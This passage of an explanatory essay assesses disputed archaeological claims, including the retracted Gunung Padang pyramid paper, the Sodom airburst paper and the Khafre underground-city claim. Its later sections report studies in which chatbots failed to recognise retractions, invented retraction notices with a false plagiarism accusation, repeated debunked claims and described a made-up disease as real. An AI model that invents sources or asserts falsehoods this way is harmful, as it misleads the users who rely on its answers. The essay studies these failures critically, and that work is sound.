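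Training helped a great deal. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 for accurate probabilities, and the best version adjusted its probabilities by nearly the right amount. They then trained another version on two of the three biological fields and tested it on the third. It still gave sensible probabilities there, possibly because half the hypotheses in that field were true too, but it lost much of its ability to pick out the true ones. A model trained this way on biology might therefore learn to speak cautiously about ancient footprints without learning why pine pollen is a better check on ditchgrass seeds than lake mud is.

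## Gunung Padang, a peer-reviewed claim that was retracted

Most archaeologists reject the Cerutti Mastodon paper, although a leading journal published it. In October 2023, another journal, *Archaeological Prospection*, published a paper that dated buried construction at Gunung Padang, a hilltop site in West Java, to as early as 25,000 BCE. The journal itself retracted the paper in March 2024. For those five months, anyone whose rule was to trust peer-reviewed papers had grounds to believe in a pyramid more than twice as old as Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, the oldest known megalithic site.

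Five stone terraces run along the flat top of the hill, an extinct volcano. Their builders used natural columns of basaltic andesite, a lava that can split into long prisms as it cools. Indonesian archaeologists have studied the terraces since 1979 and see them as an unusually large example of a type common in the country. All sides agree that people built the terraces but disagree about what lies under them.

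### Four layers and a possible chamber

In *Geo-archaeological prospecting of Gunung Padang buried prehistoric pyramid in West Java, Indonesia*, Natawidjaja, Bachtiar and colleagues (2023) reported surveys they had carried out between 2011 and 2014. Danny Hilman Natawidjaja, a geologist at Indonesia's national research agency, led the work. The team dug trenches and drilled cores at seven places. They also used radar to detect underground boundaries, electrodes to measure the ground's electrical resistance, and sensors to time the vibrations from sledgehammer blows and firecrackers. They distinguished four layers from the results.

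| Layer | What the team found | When the team thinks people built it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Visible terraces and topsoil | 2000–1100 BCE |
| Unit 2 | Stone columns lying side by side, with fine material between them | 6000–5500 BCE |
| Unit 3 | Badly weathered columns and rounded boulders | 25,000–14,000 BCE |
| Unit 4 | Solid lava, supposedly sculpted | During or before the Unit 3 phase |

The team interpreted Unit 2 as masonry because its columns lie parallel to the layer, whereas in undisturbed lava they would lie at right angles to it. The columns also vary in shape and have about five centimetres of what the team calls mortar between them. Flint Dibble, an archaeologist at Cardiff University, replied in Scientific American's *Experts Doubt Claims that World's Oldest Pyramid Was Discovered in Indonesia* that stones rolling down a hill tend to line up by themselves. Natawidjaja answered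 that some of the columns weigh 300 kilograms and lie too neatly for that.

The team also inferred a chamber about 10 metres wide, 10 high and 15 long. The ground there resisted electric current very strongly and carried vibrations slowly, as an empty space would, and 32,000 litres of drilling water drained away through a borehole elsewhere on the hill. But water can also drain into fractured volcanic rock, and when the team drilled more than 20 metres down in search of the main chamber, they found no large cavity. Natawidjaja and colleagues acknowledge that several different underground structures can produce the same electrical readings.

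### How old soil became an old building

The dates come from 12 samples of organic soil. Only three are from the Ice Age, and they came from two boreholes.

A radiocarbon date on soil shows roughly when the plants and other organisms in it died. If the soil has not moved since, it also formed there at roughly that time. To date a building from soil, an archaeologist also needs evidence linking the soil to the builders. A hearth sealed under a wall would provide this, because people lit the fire and the wall must be later than the hearth. Soil between two stones is not enough, because it could have formed there naturally, washed in, or already been ancient when somebody shovelled it into place.

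The laboratory work is probably sound. Bill Farley, an archaeologist at Southern Connecticut State University, told Scientific American that the oldest soil was accurately dated but contained no charcoal, bone fragments or other signs of people. Natawidjaja and colleagues did consider contamination, but mainly from modern roots, which would make a sample look too young. They went wrong in interpreting the dates. They wrote that the samples "were believed to contain traces of bio-organic activities" from during and after construction, which assumes that there was construction. Artnet News reported that the website Southeast Asian Archaeology compared this to dating the soil under the Eiffel Tower and concluding that the tower is 20,000 years old.

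Soil deep inside an extinct volcano is likely to be very old whether or not anyone ever built there. The likelihood ratio for an old soil date is therefore close to 1, like that for the uranium date of the mastodon bones, and more soil dates would not raise it.

A careful reader could have found other problems in the paper's own data. In the borehole with the oldest date, the soil at 7.5 metres was dated to about 25,000 BCE, but the soil at 11.3 metres was dated about 3,500 years younger. Deeper soil should be older if nothing has disturbed it, so either the soil has moved or one of the dates is misleading. The team later dug a trench at the same spot and found fresh boulders at the bottom and more decayed ones towards the surface. Elsewhere in the paper, the team describes this pattern as normal for natural weathering and treats its absence from another exposure as a sign of human work.

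Charcoal from the visible terraces, which everyone agrees people built, provides another check on the soil dates. Lutfi Yondri, an Indonesian archaeologist who has excavated the site, reports that charcoal directly associated with the architecture is about 2,100 years old, according to Times Higher Education's *Paper claiming world's oldest pyramid retracted over error*. Natawidjaja's team used soil from the same layer and got an age of 3,100 to 4,000 years. Unless the charcoal comes from a later phase of use, the soil dates are at least a thousand years too old.

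### The retraction and the reply

*Archaeological Prospection* retracted the paper on 18 March 2024, after specialists in geophysics, archaeology and radiocarbon dating complained. Retraction Watch's *Controversial pyramid paper retracted* (2024) quotes the notice, which identifies a "major error" that the reviewers missed: the soil samples were not associated with artefacts or features that anyone could reliably call man-made. The notice also states that the pyramid interpretation "is incorrect", but that does not follow from the error. If the samples do not date a building, the claim has lost its support but could still be true. The case against it depends on other evidence, such as Yondri's finding that people in the region were living in caves between 12,000 and 6,000 years ago and left no sign of sophisticated stonework.

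All 12 members of the team disagreed with the retraction. Natawidjaja told Retraction Watch that the publisher had not given them enough evidence of the supposed error, and the team called the decision "a severe form of censorship" on Facebook. According to Ives's New York Times report, *Study about purported ancient 'pyramid' in Indonesia is retracted*, they also maintain that the soil layers were man-made and included artefacts. Greek Reporter carried their statement that the layers contained numerous small, portable artefacts.

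This is the part of the reply that matters, because artefacts sealed inside Unit 3 would supply the link that the soil lacks. But the main text of the paper describes only one candidate, a stone shaped like a *kujang*, a traditional Sundanese dagger. Natawidjaja argues that its regular shape and unusual material show that somebody made it, while Dibble sees no sign that anyone worked it. The team found it on top of the decayed rock, so even a genuine dagger might only show that somebody was there after the rock formed.

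The complaint about censorship is weak, since the team can still dig, publish and argue. A stronger objection is that journals normally leave disputes over interpretation to published replies. Dibble welcomed the retraction but could think of only one similar case in archaeology. He guessed that the editors of both journals were embarrassed, and that the researchers' links to well-known pseudoarchaeological ideas might have contributed. Graham Hancock, who had featured the site on television, proofread the Gunung Padang manuscript. If Dibble is right, papers with equally poor reasoning but less publicity may never be retracted, so readers can't take the absence of a retraction as a sign of quality.

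### Sodom and the exploding comet

*Scientific Reports* took much longer to retract a paper about Tall el-Hammam, a Bronze Age city near the Dead Sea. In the paper, published in September 2021, 21 researchers claimed that an object from space had exploded in the air and destroyed the city about 3,600 years ago. Their evidence included pottery and sediment that had melted at high temperatures. They also suggested that the event could have inspired the biblical story of Sodom.

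Jaret and Harris (2022), in *No mineralogic or geochemical evidence of impact at Tall el-Hammam*, replied that mineral and chemical evidence is the only accepted way to confirm an impact, and that the reported data did not meet that standard. They suggested that ancient smelting might have melted the material. The error resembles the one at Gunung Padang, because the melting was real but could have had a cause other than the one proposed.

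There were also problems with the team's conduct. Retraction Watch's *Sodom comet paper to be retracted two years after editor's note* (2025) describes a correction in which the team acknowledged "inappropriate" manipulation of several dozen figures. A second correction replaced a figure that the physicist Mark Boslough said the team had mislabelled and misinterpreted. The journal added a warning to the paper in 2023 and retracted it on 24 April 2025, more than three and a half years after publication. Allen West, a co-author, accused a small group of critics of stifling discussion and said the team would republish the article with new data.

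In August 2023, the same journal had retracted a paper that blamed an airburst for the decline of the Hopewell culture in North America. The editors' reason was that the data did not support an airburst or its supposed effect (Tankersley, Meyers and colleagues, 2023, *Retraction Note*).

### What peer review can and cannot vouch for

Peer review usually means that a few specialists have read a manuscript and thought it fit to publish. They seldom repeat the work. Dibble suggested to Retraction Watch that the Gunung Padang paper used so many methods that hardly anyone could judge them all, and that probably none of the reviewers knew the local archaeology. This is a guess, but it is plausible because a geophysicist could find the radar survey competent and assume that someone else had checked the link between the soil and the stones. *Retraction and Reflection* (2025), an article in *ArcheoSciences*,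 also blames oversights in peer review and warns that people increasingly exploit archaeological prospecting for fringe narratives.

A claim that has passed peer review is still more likely to be sound than one that has appeared only in a paperback. Journals also reviewed Ossendrijver's reading of the Jupiter tablets and the main work on the Antikythera mechanism. But review happens once, before most specialists have seen the work. Critics of the Gunung Padang paper responded in public within weeks, and the journal was investigating by late November 2023. A model that deferred to archaeologists in general would have rejected the pyramid claim at that point, four months earlier than a model that deferred to the journal.

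A language model could reach the right verdict because its training text or a search result mentions the retraction, or because it can identify the flaw from the argument alone. To tell which, an experimenter could give a model the reported dates and layers for an invented hill, describing the samples as soil from between the stones in half the versions and as charcoal from hearths sealed inside the walls in the other half. A model that can identify the flaw should rate the charcoal versions as far more convincing, whereas one that has merely learned to reject very old pyramids would reject both kinds.

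### Asking models what has been retracted

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, tested the simpler of these abilities, knowing about the retraction, in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026). The study covers research in general, not archaeology. Thelwall started from a list of retracted or questionable articles and kept those that had attracted the most attention on social media, to give the models the best possible chance. He then removed articles without abstracts and any that journals had not retracted before October 2023, which left 161.

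Thelwall gave each title and abstract to three models without web access: GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. All three had training cutoffs in mid-2024, at least nine months after the last retraction in the set. Thelwall asked each model whether the article had been retracted and, if so, why, and also requested a copy of the retraction notice.

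GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 25 and DeepSeek 19. They wrongly classified the other articles, 82, 84 and 88 percent of the total, as not retracted. All three were right about the same 14 articles, where chance would have produced an overlap of fewer than one, which suggests that the models had learned something real about a few notorious cases. All three were wrong about 125, so someone who consulted every model and believed any warning would have caught only 36.

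When a model correctly said that an article had been retracted and gave details, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. It often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. Gemma, for instance, included data fabrication among the reasons for the retraction of a famous paper on superconductivity, but the official notice lists misreported materials, measurements and data processing. A model could similarly tell a user that the Gunung Padang paper was retracted for fraud, although the retraction notice contains no such allegation.

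The results may understate the models' knowledge, because the prompt told them to answer "from its title and abstract". Many of the wrong answers said that the text gave no indication of a retraction, which is a reasonable reply to that instruction. A plain question such as "What happened to this paper?" might have produced more information. But anyone who pastes an abstract into a chatbot and asks whether the work still stands could get the same false reassurance.

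To measure how often the models wrongly labeled articles as retracted, Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, from eight MDPI journals. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, 40 of them from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma. They correctly answered "not retracted" 48,977 times, so the error rate among usable answers was about 0.1 percent. In another 46,968 cases, they gave no answer or didn't follow the required format. In some of the wrong answers, the model invented an elaborate retraction notice, including one that falsely accused researchers of plagiarism.

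With only titles and abstracts, there were 28 false alarms and 48,803 correct answers. Since the test of retracted articles used the same kind of input, the two results give a likelihood ratio for each answer, pooled over the three models:

> ratio for "retracted" = (73 / 483) / (28 / 48,831) ≈ 264

> ratio for "not retracted" = (410 / 483) / (48,803 / 48,831) ≈ 0.85

If someone thinks a paper has a 50 percent chance of having been retracted, a model's answer that it has not should lower that chance only to 46 percent. A "retracted" answer is far more informative. If one paper in 1,000 had been retracted, that answer would raise the chance to about 21 percent. This is enough to justify a minute's check on the journal's website, although Thelwall concludes that it seems safe to ignore such answers. The 21 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary papers, because the retracted articles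 were famous and the MDPI articles mostly were not.

A follow-up experiment bears on whether models can detect a flaw unaided. Thelwall gave the same models the full text of the MDPI articles and asked whether each contained any "clear errors" in its methods, telling them to leave out anything they were unsure about. The models reported clear errors in most of the articles, from 58 percent for GPT OSS and DeepSeek on a humanities journal to almost 100 percent for Gemma on a sustainability journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, some alleged errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible, and those were too complex to settle.

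A model that finds fault with nearly everything would also have found fault with the Gunung Padang paper, so its criticism would not show that it can tell bad papers from good ones. Thelwall did not run this experiment on the retracted articles, so nobody can calculate a discrimination gap from it. The three models are also smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be much better at telling a fatal error from a misprint.

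### What web search changes

Training data alone isn't enough to identify retracted papers, because journals can retract a paper after a model has finished training. The Tall el-Hammam retraction came months after the cutoffs of all three of Thelwall's models, so it couldn't have been in their training data. Thelwall notes that chatbots with web search can look up an article's status, but did not test whether they do.

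Clear labels seem to help a great deal. Three articles in the MDPI collection had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and with the full text the models gave the right answer in eight cases out of nine. Some of the web pages that a search might find carry equally plain warnings. *New evidence strongly suggests Indonesia's Gunung Padang is oldest known pyramid* (Yirka, 2023), on the science news site Phys.org, now has a retraction note above the story. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS put the label in the headline of its article on Tall el-Hammam, *Retracted* (2021).

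Other pages could mislead an assistant that reads only one or two results. The University of Indonesia's research catalogue lists the paper by Natawidjaja and colleagues under its original title, with an abstract that begins with a claim of "compelling evidence". Hancock's website hosts a copy downloaded in October 2023, before the retraction, so the copy doesn't mention it. In August 2026, Sputnik Türkiye said in the headline of *Tarih kitapları son bulgularla baştan yazılabilir* (2026) that new findings could rewrite the history books, and asked who had built the 25,000-year-old pyramid.

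Sceptical coverage contains mistakes as well. Times Higher Education wrote that glaciers had enveloped the pyramid's core, but the team had written that builders enveloped it in stone during the last glacial period. Artnet News reported that most earlier estimates put the site's age at around 6,000 years, nearly three times the age of Yondri's charcoal. A model that relied on these reports could reject the pyramid claim and still misdate the terraces.

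An assistant would do better to look up the paper's current status at the journal than to search for "Gunung Padang pyramid" and summarise the results. But that check would fail if West's team republished the Tall el-Hammam article elsewhere, because the new version would have no retraction notice. The assistant would then have to judge whether the new data resolved Jaret and Harris's objections.

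## The claim of a city under the Khafre pyramid

On 15 March 2025, Corrado Malanga and Filippo Biondi held a press conference in Italy where they claimed that there is a city under the pyramid of Khafre, the second largest at Giza in Egypt. Malanga is a retired chemist from the University of Pisa who has also written books about aliens, and Biondi is an engineer who was then associated with the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. They published no paper on the city, so critics could not complain to a journal, as critics of the Gunung Padang and Tall el-Hammam papers could.

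Proponents of the claim said that satellite radar had revealed eight vertical shafts under the pyramid, with spiral paths around them. *Controversy over Pyramid claims* (El-Aref, 2025) reports that each shaft is supposed to be 648 metres long, with two chambers at the bottom measuring 80 metres by 80. Further chambers and tunnels supposedly reach a depth of two kilometres. The pyramid itself is 136 metres high. If the two chambers are hollow cubes, digging them would have produced about a million cubic metres of rubble. *Is there really a secret city under Egypt's pyramids?* (Moss, 2025), published in National Geographic, reports that the structures were supposed to be 38,000 years old.

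### A paper about a different pyramid

Many people took the claim seriously because Malanga and Biondi had doctorates and a peer-reviewed paper in *Remote Sensing*. But that paper, *Synthetic Aperture Radar Doppler Tomography Reveals Details of Undiscovered High-Resolution Internal Structure* (Biondi and Malanga, 2022), describes unknown rooms and corridors inside the Great Pyramid, the tomb of Khufu, and does not report a city under Khafre's pyramid.

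News coverage soon confused the Khafre claim with the earlier paper on Khufu's pyramid. Three days after the press conference, Reese's *SAR Scan of Khafre Pyramid Shows Huge Underground Structures* (2025) introduced the discovery by citing the Khufu paper. On 22 March, the news site The Watchers (2025) cited both the Khufu paper and Reese's article. Sportskeeda's *How much is 648 metres to feet?* said that the pair had first published their discovery in 2022. Even Moss, who was sceptical, described the 2022 paper as a study of Khafre's pyramid. Anyone who looked up the paper would have found a real article with the right names and method, but it was about Khufu's pyramid.

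The paper was weak evidence for the claim in any case. In the preprint, Biondi and Malanga write that the builders used mainly granite, but most of the pyramid is limestone. They give the imaging mode as "stripmap" in a table and "spotlight" in the text, and they also contradict themselves about the polarization of the radar signal. They say they are open to the idea that an advanced civilization existed before the known timeline. The physicist Amelia Carolina Sparavigna points out that they also got the pyramid's name wrong.

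Reviewers had noticed some of the problems. *Claim*, a discussion on the debunking forum Metabunk, quotes one who complained that the radar images had no meaningful scale. The reviewer suspected that the two men had stretched the images and a sketch of the pyramid until the features seemed to match. Lawrence Conyers, a specialist in archaeological radar at the University of Denver, told the editor that he would not recommend publication unless someone who understood the equations also reviewed the paper. The journal accepted it about six weeks after submission.

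On 10 August 2026, the journal retracted the paper over "serious methodological flaws and statistical errors", according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts paper claiming network of corridors inside the Great Pyramid of Giza*. Biondi and Malanga disagreed with the retraction. Two weeks later, Biondi shared a History Channel episode about the structures on X. In October, Natural News' *Radar scans suggest that a vast, ancient underground city lies beneath the Giza Pyramids* (2026) presented the discovery as a challenge to mainstream Egyptology.

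### What the satellite can measure

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, is a way of getting sharp images from a small antenna. The satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes as it moves along its orbit. A computer then combines the echoes as though a single antenna had stretched along that whole section of the orbit. Vattulainen, Lotti and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Spaceborne SAR Micro-Motion Measurement for Vibration-Based SHM*, give the formula for the resolution along the orbit:

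> resolution = wavelength × distance / (2 × satellite speed × recording time)

The Khufu preprint lists a height of 650 kilometres, a speed of 7 kilometres a second and a recording time of 5 seconds. With a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, the formula gives a resolution of roughly 30 centimetres on the surface. But Moss reports that in conditions like those at Giza, such radar detects things no more than two metres down. Conyers told The Washington Times (2025) that he had never got radar signals to penetrate more than about 30 feet (9 metres) of ground.

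Many critics went no further than objecting that radio waves penetrate solid rock poorly, which Biondi and Malanga concede in the first sentence of their abstract. They say instead that wind, Cairo's traffic and the Nile make the pyramid vibrate, that the satellite can measure the vibrations at the surface, and that these carry information about the interior. Malanga described this as turning light into sound, which he said makes granite "more transparent than glass".

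Satellites can measure some surface vibrations. If a point on the ground moves towards or away from the satellite during the recording, it appears in the wrong place in the image:

> apparent shift = speed of the point × distance / satellite speed

With the same distance and satellite speed, a point moving at 1 millimetre a second appears about 9 centimetres out of place. To follow a vibration, researchers divide the recording into short, overlapping pieces, make a blurrier image from each, and track a bright point from one image to the next. Biondi had already used this method on bridges and on the Mosul Dam in Iraq, but he had no instruments on the structures to check the results.

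Vattulainen and colleagues ran that check by fixing a metal reflector to a shaking machine in open grass and comparing its true motion, recorded by a sensor, with what a satellite measured on nine passes. The satellite detected vibrations of between 1 and 4 cycles a second, with a typical movement as small as a tenth of a millimetre. Accuracy fell as the motion slowed. In the three simplest tests, the correlation between the satellite's measurements and the true motion dropped from 0.95 for the fastest motion to 0.73 for the slowest.

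This supports only the first step of Biondi and Malanga's method, and only under very favourable conditions. Background vibration in the ground is typically about a thousandth of a millimetre or less, at least a hundred times smaller than the smallest motion in the tests. A weathered limestone block is also a much worse target than a lone metal reflector. Conyers likewise says the movements are far too small for a satellite to detect.

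The second step, from surface vibrations to a picture of what lies hundreds of metres down, is harder still. Waves generally cannot reveal distant objects much smaller than their own wavelength. If sound travels through limestone at about 3,000 metres a second, then at the highest frequency in the reflector tests:

> wavelength = 3,000 / 4 = 750 metres

That wavelength is longer than the supposed shafts. Imaging an 80-metre chamber would require frequencies nearly ten times as high, and imaging a spiral path would require far higher ones.

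### The same structures under the Nile

Biondi has cited several results as evidence that the method works. *Scanning inside volcanoes with synthetic aperture radar echography* (Biondi, 2022) presents images reaching about 3 kilometres below Vesuvius. His main check was to compare two of them by eye with maps of electrical resistance. A contributor to the Metabunk discussion noticed that bright areas seemed to match high resistance in one comparison and low resistance in the other. Biondi has also said that the method detected the Gran Sasso physics laboratory, 1.4 kilometres inside an Italian mountain. He knew its depth beforehand, so this shows little unless the method finds nothing at that depth in mountains without a laboratory.

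An unnamed writer with no background in radar tried a comparison of this kind in 2026, after Biondi encouraged people to do so on Joe Rogan's podcast. The results appeared online as *Are there hidden structures below the pyramids of Giza?* The writer ran the published method on two patches of the same radar scene, one over the Great Pyramid and one over empty desert. None of the 240 combinations of settings distinguished the two, and the desert gave a slightly stronger response at the depth of the known chambers. The writer then ran the method on 20 places, including farmland, central Cairo and the Nile. Their depth profiles had an average correlation of 0.975 with the Great Pyramid's.

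The writer explains that a single satellite pass views the pyramid from almost the same angle throughout. The writer calculates that the method would blur together everything within a vertical distance of 285 metres, while the King's Chamber is only 43 metres above the base. The software still produces a picture, and fills the gaps with patterns that look like structures. In a simulation with six images and only a few shallow chambers, it produced striking shapes far below them. With 200 images, these shapes mostly disappeared.

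This is unreviewed work by an amateur, and a mistake in replicating the method could also make every place look alike. The simulation with 200 images is some reassurance, since the reconstruction worked when it had enough data, and the code and data are public, so specialists can look for mistakes. Biondi may also have used a different procedure from the one he published. His paper lists images from six dates, although it describes a method that needs only one, and he told Rogan that the team had made more than 200 scans. If the result holds, the likelihood ratio for a bright shape under Khafre's pyramid is close to 1, because the method would show one whether or not anything was there.

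Other evidence against the city doesn't depend on radar. The water table at Giza is only a few dozen metres down, so the shafts would have been under water for most of their length. Yasser Al-Shayeb, a professor of rock engineering at Cairo University, told El-Aref that the plateau is made up of well-studied layers of limestone with small natural gaps, and that the known chamber under the Great Pyramid is just 30 metres below ground.

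Some of the official rebuttals were weaker. Zahi Hawass, a former Egyptian antiquities minister, objected that nobody had used radar inside Khafre's pyramid, which is irrelevant to a claim based on satellite data. Mohamed Ismail Khaled, the head of Egypt's antiquities council, said that neither of the men making the claim was qualified in remote sensing, although Biondi had published research in the field. A model that deferred to these officials would have reached the right verdict but might also have repeated their weak reasons.

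### Counting muons

Researchers have found hidden spaces at Giza, and they made the best-known discovery by detecting particles called muons. Muons form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, and many have enough energy to pass through a building. Dense material stops some of them, so a detector inside a pyramid should count more muons from directions with less stone.

*The ScIDEP Muon Radiography Project at the Egyptian Pyramid of Khafre* (Gamal, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 160 muons a second strike each square metre of ground at sea level. It estimates that only 1.44 a second, fewer than one in a hundred, reach the burial chamber of Khafre's pyramid. Researchers therefore have to collect data for a long time before they can distinguish a gap from chance variation.

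The physicist Luis Alvarez tried this in Khafre's pyramid and reported in 1970 that he had found no new chambers, which shows that the method can give a negative result. In 2017, the ScanPyramids project reported a large void above the Grand Gallery, the sloping passage that leads to the King's Chamber in Khufu's pyramid. The researchers used three kinds of detector: photographic film, plastic that flashes when a particle hits it, and a chamber of gas. These detectors can fail in different ways, so their agreement is strong evidence for the void.

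The team also claimed less than it could have. According to Nature Asia, the void is at least 30 metres long and has about the same cross-section as the Grand Gallery, which is eight metres high. Mehdi Tayoubi, one of the project's leaders, said the team was sure the void existed, but that it might be level or sloping and might be more than one space. PBS News put that uncertainty in its headline, *Why cosmic rays can't yet reveal what's inside this Great Pyramid's hidden void* (2017). No one has seen the void directly. Ancient Origins' *Nine Years On, What Is the Great Pyramid's Big Void?* reported that Egyptian and German researchers were using sound waves in late 2026 to test its size and shape.

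The same project found a smaller space with muons, a corridor behind the north face of Khufu's pyramid. Researchers on the site then located it with ground-based radar, ultrasound and electrical measurements, and in 2023 they pushed a tiny camera between the stones and photographed it. Its existence is therefore no longer in doubt. (Gamal and colleagues mistakenly place this corridor in Khafre's pyramid, so specialists mix up the two buildings as well.)

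Ground-based radar works at Giza when the target is close. 2plus2's *Піраміда, що зберігала секрети 4 тисячі років* (2026) describes how a team from Cairo and Munich combined radar with ultrasound and electrical measurements to find two cavities in Menkaure's pyramid, the smallest of the main three. The cavities are about 1.4 and 1.13 metres behind the east face.

Muon imaging can't show whether there is a city under the pyramid, because muons come from the sky and a detector has to be below whatever it images. The new detectors that Gamal and colleagues are building for Khafre's burial chamber will image the stone above them. Even if they find a chamber, it won't be evidence of shafts underneath.

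### Asking chatbots before the fact check

In March 2025, the Khafre claim was newer than any chatbot's training cutoff, and most pages a web search could find repeated claims from the press conference. Since February 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots in similar conditions. Shortly before it publishes a fact check, when there are probably few reliable pages about the claim, a reporter writes a neutral question and puts it to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. Staff assess the answers and ask the question again after the fact check is online.

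Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several models. For example, Grok and two Gemini models misidentified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a large fire in Belfast. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

The fact checks often helped, but on five claims at least one model repeated its mistake after publication. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

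Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them. Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were probably available, so they don't show what users saw on the first day. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves, so a model that could not open a link may have been guessing. Most of the claims were also about pictures and videos, and working out where someone filmed a fire is a different task from judging whether a satellite can detect anything through limestone.

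In one error closer to the Khafre case, a model cited sources without assessing their reliability. Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that the King had intervened in London's affairs. As evidence, it cited fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks.

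### A disease with four sources

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this more directly by inventing a disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how she and her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024, they put two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which does not require peer review.

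The papers contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's invented name means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states, "This entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. Some researchers also cited the papers, apparently without reading them.

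Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which implied that it existed, and at the time hardly any page would have contradicted them. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which is more worrying because the user had not suggested the diagnosis. The published answers show that chatbots made this mistake, but not how often. They came from the models of early 2024. Since the posts were only a few months old, at least some of the chatbots probably found them by searching. The experiment would be hard to repeat with the same disease because it now has a Wikipedia page.

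### Twenty articles and one press conference

The four documents about bixonimania all came from one team, so they were no better as evidence than one of them alone. Most of the early articles about Khafre had the same defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enthusiastic article is twice as likely to appear if the city exists as if it doesn't, and that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. If 20 such articles were independent, the ratios would multiply:

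> odds = 1/10,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 to 1

If all 20 articles repeat one press conference, the ratio is still 2 and the odds are 1 to 5,000. This is a more extreme form of the problem of shared errors from White Sands, because the articles add no measurements. A model that searches the web and counts the pages in favour is in effect making the first calculation, even if its answer includes no odds.

The table shows what a search could have found as time passed.

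| Date | Page or event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | Press conference | Pictures, but no data to check |
| 18 March 2025 | Reese | Repetition |
| 22 March 2025 | The Watchers | Repetition, with a warning that nobody had reviewed the claim |
| 27 March 2025 | The Washington Times | Conyers's experience of how deep radar reaches |
| 8 April 2025 | El-Aref | Geology of the plateau |
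| 16 April 2025 | Moss | Depth of the water table |
| January 2026 | Vattulainen and colleagues | Measured limits of vibration tracking |
| 2026 | Attempt to reproduce the method | Similar results for pyramid, desert and river |
| 10 August 2026 | Retraction of the Khufu paper | Editors' finding of serious flaws |
| 7 October 2026 | Natural News | Repetition |

Counting pages would also have given the right answer at some points, for example if a search in mid-April returned mostly sceptical articles. To find out whether a model weighs its sources, an experimenter could invent a radar discovery at another site and supply the search results. Some sets of results would contain two articles repeating the announcement, and others twenty. Half the sets of each size would also include a report of a test in which the method gave the same picture over empty desert. If the model weighs evidence, the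 extra articles should barely change its credence in the discovery, while the desert test should lower it sharply.

Search can help even when nearly all the results repeat one another, if the model opens the original source. On 22 March 2025, both references at the end of The Watchers' story led to the Khufu paper, one directly and one through Reese. The paper's title names the Great Pyramid, and its abstract begins with a limitation of the method, which is that radar penetrates solid objects poorly.

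## Göbekli Tepe and the lost Ice Age civilization

Nobody doubts that the stone pillars at Göbekli Tepe, a hilltop mound in south-eastern Turkey, exist, whereas critics doubt that there is a city under Khafre's pyramid. Archaeologists and Graham Hancock roughly agree that the oldest pillars are about 11,500 years old. Archaeologists think local hunter-gatherers put them up, while Hancock thinks survivors of a lost civilization taught the hunter-gatherers how. A model therefore has to compare two explanations of the same stones, and archaeologists have substantially revised theirs since the 1990s.

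### Monuments before farming

Klaus Schmidt of the German Archaeological Institute began excavating Göbekli Tepe in 1995. His team uncovered round and oval buildings up to 20 metres across, with T-shaped limestone pillars set into the walls and two taller ones in the middle. The two central pillars in Building D are 5.5 metres high and weigh an estimated eight tons each, according to Archaeology's *Last Stand of the Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021). Their carved arms, hands and fox-pelt loincloths show that they represent people.

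Dietrich, Meister and colleagues (2019), in *Cereal processing at Early Neolithic Göbekli Tepe, southeastern Turkey*, give a radiocarbon date of 9745–9314 BCE for clay mortar from Building D's wall. This is much better evidence than the soil dates from Gunung Padang, because the builders mixed the mortar themselves.

People without domesticated crops or animals evidently built on a large scale at Göbekli Tepe. Archaeologists had long thought that villages and farming came first, and that people built monuments only once they had surplus food. But the animal bones at the site all come from wild species, and the cereals identified there are wild too. Some of the region's earliest domesticated grain comes from Nevalı Çori, a village founded around 8400 BCE, roughly a thousand years after builders mixed the mortar at Göbekli Tepe.

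Schmidt also thought that nobody had lived on the hill, that scattered bands gathered there for rituals, and that the need to feed these gatherings pushed people into farming. He summed this up as "First the temple, then the city".

That part of his account has not lasted. Clare, who took over the institute's research after Schmidt's death, explains in *Göbekli Tepe, Turkey* (2020) that the temple theory rested on three observations: the buildings were special, and the site had no houses and no reliable water. After about 22 years of fieldwork, the team's blog, The Tepe Telegrams, still reported no typical houses. Archaeologists then dug down to bedrock where a protective roof needed foundations, and found small round houses, hearths, bone tools and waste from bead-making. They also found a rock-cut pit eight metres wide that may have held rainwater.

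The team has also changed its mind about the rubble inside the monuments. Schmidt believed people had buried the buildings deliberately. Moritz Kinzel, an archaeologist trained as an architect, noticed that the walls nearest the slope were in the worst condition, as they would be if debris had slid downhill into them. In 2019, Dietrich and colleagues still thought people had probably placed the lowest layers on purpose, partly because two carved heads lay beside a pillar in Building D.

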